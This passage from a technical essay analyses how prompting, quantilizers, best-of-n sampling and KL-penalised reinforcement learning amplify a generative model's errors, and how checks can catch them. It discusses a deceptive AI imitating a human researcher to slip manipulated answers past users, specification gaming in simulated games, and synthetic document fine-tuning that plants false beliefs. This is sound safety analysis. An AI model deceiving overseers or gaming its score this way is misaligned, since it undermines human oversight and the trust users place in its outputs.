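Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide a problem into parts and prompt the model for each part separately. If each of ten prompts describes an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, each can amplify an error by a factor of at most 1,000. This works only for problems that people can work on in parallel, and each run adds another chance of a manipulated answer. If that chance is 1% and the runs are independent, a user should expect about one manipulated answer in every 100 runs.

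### Capping the selection

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a decision rule with an explicit limit on how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected usefulness for some goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

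Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which scores well but would be disastrous. Picking a plan at random leads to disaster 0.1% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring plan may do so every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten, so the chance of disaster is at most 10%.

To prove the general limit, write B(a) for the base probability of an action and S(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cutoff get exactly B(a)/q and actions below it get zero. The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. Since the actions at or above the cutoff have a total base probability of at least q, this remainder is at most B(a)/q too. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

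$$\sum_a S(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, however harm is distributed across actions. No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Any such rule must give each action a probability of at most B(a)/q, where B(a) is the action's base probability, because exceeding that cap would break the guarantee if only that action were harmful. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under this cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1.

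The sum on the right uses the distribution that the quantilizer samples from. If that distribution is learned, the model's errors can also raise the probability of disaster. Let h be the probability of disaster under the true distribution and ε the model's total variation distance from it. After selection, the probability of disaster is at most (h + ε)/q. With h at one in a million, ε at one in 100,000 and q = 0.01, this bound is about one in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the model's error.

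#### When the guarantee fails

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) separates an action's value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. A quantilizer's guarantee holds if the hidden part has limited average harm and no action has a large hidden benefit. Without the second condition, the expected harm has no limit. Suppose two actions are equally likely, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may always choose the harmful action, and the same is true with any larger number in place of 1,000. Carey proves that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

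He also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score misrepresented the goal. Systems that maximised the score exploited the difference. A car that should have driven over a hill to the finish stayed on the slope, a hopping robot leaned forward until it fell, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that imitated only the best-scoring human games did better than these systems in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The top 1% of the human games came to about 38 for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball, so a small q may have left too few games to imitate.

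MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system selects the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. A language model that selected among tokens one at a time would have the same problem, so the selection should apply to whole texts.

#### Prompts as quantilizers

Conditioning on E multiplies the probability of each text in E by 1/P(E), just as a quantilizer with q = P(E) multiplies the probability of each action it keeps. Carey wrote in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that one can model GPT-3 as a quantilizer, but with very weak guarantees, because q is the probability that a person would write the prompt.

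The remark is correct as a worst case but too pessimistic for ordinary prompts. If the continuation depends only on the kind of request, q is the probability of that kind of request, no matter how unusual the wording is.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers the opposite construction, which builds a quantilizer by prompting a generative model to describe what a good person would do, sampling many answers and returning one of the best. He concludes that this adds little to the model itself. More selection makes the answers more capable, but it also favours ones that are improbable under the trusted distribution, including answers from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. It also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, equivalent to halving the possibilities ten times.

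One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the base distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. In this reader's view, they were never meant to make generative models safer. The reader worried more about a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with, and thought that training a second model on the filtered answers might avoid the extra computing.

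Another reader objected that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Carey's theorem, however, allows individual hidden costs of any size, provided that their average under the base distribution has an upper limit and hidden benefits are limited too. It may still be impossible to establish a limit on that average for a language model.

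As Jermyn describes, selection can itself amplify errors. Picking the top thousandth of outputs can enlarge an error as much as imposing a condition with a probability of one in a thousand, and selecting after an unlikely prompt multiplies the two factors. But the user sets q, the fraction kept, and so knows the limit on the amplification from selection, whereas the P(E) of a prompt is usually unknown.

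### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The most common form of selection is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a text x only if x is among the n samples, which has probability at most nQ(x), so the amplification factor is at most n. In the example with 1,000 plans, if the disastrous plan has the highest score, best-of-100 returns it whenever it is sampled, which happens 9.5% of the time. This is close to the 10% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

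Developers can also build the selection into the model through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens if reward is the only objective. The ideal result is a model that always writes the single text with the highest reward. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty, β times the relative entropy of the new model from the original Q. The best possible model is then

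$$\pi(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where r(x) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with Q as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence that the reward provides about each text. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z, the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ under Q, is at least 1. No text can therefore become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was.

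| Method | What the user or developer sets | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the condition E | 1/P(E) |
| Quantilizer | the top fraction q | 1/q |
| Best-of-n | the number of samples n | n |
| Reward with KL penalty | the ratio R/β | $e^{R/\beta}$ |

The factor for a prompt is relative to P, and the others are relative to the model's own distribution.

A low cap prevents the model from reaching rare conditions. Suppose one text in a million has some property, and every text with it earns a reward of R while all others earn nothing. If R/β = 10, the cap is about 22,000, and after training only 2.2% of texts have the property. At R/β = 20 nearly all of them do, but the cap is now 485 million. The penalty limits only how often the model produces texts with the property. Their probabilities all rise by the same factor, so their proportions remain those of $Q_E$, including all its errors.

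The same cancellation preserves the odds between competing explanations. Rewarding the weather model for announcing heavy snow would make reports of real snow and the clerk's slips more common in the same proportion, so the odds between them would stay at 4 to 1. A reward from a model of human preferences also adds that model's errors. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can learn to exploit inputs on which such a reward model is wrong.

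The cap also assumes that training reaches the optimum. A weaker guarantee holds for any model that scores at least as well as the original on reward minus penalty. Its average reward can exceed the original's by at most R, so its relative entropy from the original is at most R/β. This limits the average logarithm of the factor over the new model's texts, but the factor for an individual text can still exceed the cap.

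Repeating the process removes the protection. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter suggested training a model on its better outputs so that its pretty good work gradually improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but he was not much reassured, because a continuous path might still lead from an average person to a dangerous AI. If each round keeps the top tenth of outputs and trains the next model on them, the cap on amplification relative to the original model rises to ten billion after ten rounds.

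### Training where the condition holds

A developer who knows in advance which condition users will need can make it common in the training data. If texts that satisfy E make up a share w of the data, the bound on the conditional relative entropy changes from κ/P(E) to κ/w, where κ is now the excess loss on the new mixture. For the weather model, collecting snow bulletins until they make up half of the corpus would lower the bound from 100κ to 2κ.

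The model now predicts snow on half of all days. This does no harm after the prompt "snow", but it distorts every prediction that depends on how often it snows. The developer can label the extra bulletins or correct the probability of snow afterwards. Training on extra texts also leaves less training for other material, so the model's errors under other conditions may increase.

This works when someone can collect genuine examples. There are no textbooks from the year 4000, so for a condition like that the developer has to invent the texts. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many articles, reports and forum posts as if some chosen claim were true, and the developer trains the target model on them. Researchers use this method to give models false beliefs for experiments.

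The target model then learns the distribution of the invented texts, S, which may differ from the true conditional distribution. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_{TV}(Q_E, P_E) \le d_{TV}(Q_E, S) + d_{TV}(S, P_E),$$

and training reduces only the first term on the right. If a writer who has never seen snow makes half of the invented bulletins announce heavy snow, a perfectly trained model will give heavy snow a probability of 50% after "snow", although the correct figure is 10%. When a language model writes the documents, it has to imagine the unlikely condition itself. Its own errors under that condition go into S, and the training teaches them to the target model as facts.

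There is also a risk that the model will treat the evidence as planted. A thousand documents that all support one surprising fact, with no sceptics and no older sources, are unusual. Suppose each document is 1% more probable if a developer planted it than if it is genuine, and these clues are independent. A thousand documents then multiply the odds of planting by about 21,000. It is unclear whether the model would detect such clues. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether a superhuman model would find invented documents obviously fake even if a great deal of work went into making them.

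The training loss cannot show whether a model has learned the fact or has learned that documents of a certain kind assert it, because either model can predict those documents equally well. The two models would behave differently elsewhere, for example when a user asks for a plan that depends on the fact. Training on documents is therefore still an observation conditional, and the developer has to test the model on tasks that don't resemble the documents.

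A developer can remove texts that support a competing explanation instead of adding texts that satisfy the condition. Lucassen considers leaving out data that make a manipulative AI seem likely, though this would make the model less capable. Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing all text written by AI systems, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Any AI text left in the data would be a counterexample. Even if none remained, the model could still predict text that an AI had manipulated people into writing.

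### Measuring the probability

A user would want to know how rare a condition is before imposing it. Its probability, Q(E), is easy to compute for a prompt but much harder for a property of the output, such as "the program contains a hidden fault", because ordinary sampling may never produce an example. Estimating such a probability can also alert users to a rare kind of failure in the model.

Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability that a small language model chooses a particular rare token as its next word. They drew the inputs at random from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or English words in random order. For each model and distribution they selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these reference values by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, while the methods under test could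 use only 65,536 runs. (A token at the lower limit would turn up about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value is rough.)

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one in ten of the new inputs produces the rare output, and these inputs are on average 100,000 times less probable under the original distribution than under the new one. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. To find such inputs, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing an input token would affect the output.

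The other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare output. It records the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often the token would occur under that distribution. The better of two versions splits each internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any run, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial states.

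Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than this version, which did better than fitting a normal distribution. The normal fit was barely better than always giving the same estimate, as one might expect from the earlier example of errors in the tail.

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives that code's probability. ARC is therefore more interested in activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, which might shrink a contaminant before conditioning on a rare event amplifies it.

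#### Rare stories

Wu and Hilton's method covers one token at a time. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied 100-token passages from TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They prompted it with the start of a story about a rhinoceros and examined how often the continuation would be extremely hard to read, or have an extremely high or low probability.

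Researchers adapted transition path sampling, a method from physics. The procedure cuts a continuation at a random place and lets the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version if it is closer to the rare property, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time. The researchers gradually increased the bias towards the rare property, then used the known strength of that bias to recover the original probabilities.

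This method used about as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller and gave much more precise estimates for rare continuations. The most extreme estimates sometimes changed noticeably when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The whole analysis took about a billion tokens, which Google's Gemini models process in a few seconds.

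Some of the least readable continuations had a surprisingly high probability. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Dorman and colleagues note that no person would write this and that the training data contained nothing like it. The model seems to default to repetition outside the range of its training data.

Knowing Q(E) doesn't reveal P(E). In the example, the model gives endless repetition a measurable probability, while the true probability is practically zero. All these methods use only the model, so improving them gives a more exact value of Q(E) but no information about the process that produced the data. Estimating P(E) requires either data from that process, which are scarce for the conditions in question, or an independent judgement about the world.

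Comparing Q(E) across two models can still reveal errors. If one model assigns the condition 100 times the probability that the other does, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

These methods need a test that recognises the rare event in the output. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could act as the test, for instance by judging whether a program contains bugs. Such a test could not detect the most worrying explanation, a hidden AI imitating a human researcher, because the AI's text would look the same as the researcher's own.

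### Comparing and checking outputs

A user can also look for signs of error by rewriting the prompt with different names, a different order or a different style, and comparing the outputs. If the changes are irrelevant under P, the true conditional distribution stays the same, and the model's should too. Suppose 70% of the continuations read as fiction with one wording and 30% with another. The correct share is the same for both, so at least one of these figures is off by 20 percentage points or more.

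Agreement between the two wordings does not show that the share is correct. If both give 70%, the correct share could still be 10%. In the hoax example, the model gave the wrong weight to the explanation itself, so every wording that a hoax would fit equally well gives the same wrong share.

Comparing separately trained models can catch errors that arise by chance in one training run, but it misses errors that come from data the models share. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on some question, and all wrong models give the same wrong answer. If two models' errors are independent, agreement between them lowers the chance that they are wrong to about 1.2%. If their errors come from the same web pages, so that they are always wrong together, the chance remains 10%. Comparing models trained on different data works better, but most large models learn from much the same web text,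 and restricting the data makes a model less capable.

A user learns even less about the truth by sampling the same model repeatedly. Agreement between the samples is evidence about the model's distribution, which could be wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues mention taking a majority vote over several runs to reduce the influence of an occasional manipulated answer. If each run has a 10% chance of manipulation, at least two of three runs are manipulated 2.8% of the time. But if a rival explanation has already become the more probable one and the chance per run is 91%, that figure rises to 97.7%. They add that the vote gives no protection if a single bad output could do damage, for example by attacking the computer it runs on.

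Machine checking, which Jermyn proposed for the proofs in his textbook, doesn't depend on agreement between models. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected machine checking to help little with alignment, because people knew how to verify almost none of the results they wanted and because a checker may have flaws that a superintelligent AI could exploit. Even a perfect checker confirms only the formal statement, so a proof that a training method is safe under certain assumptions doesn't apply to real systems that violate them.

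If outputs can be checked, a user can get correct ones even from a model whose conditional distribution is mostly wrong. If one output in 10,000 is correct, a user with a perfect checker needs 10,000 attempts on average to find one. But passing the check is itself an unlikely event, so conditioning on it amplifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad output in 1,000, about ten bad outputs pass for every good one. The rate at which the checker accepts bad outputs therefore has to be well below the share of correct outputs, which is harder to achieve the worse the model is.
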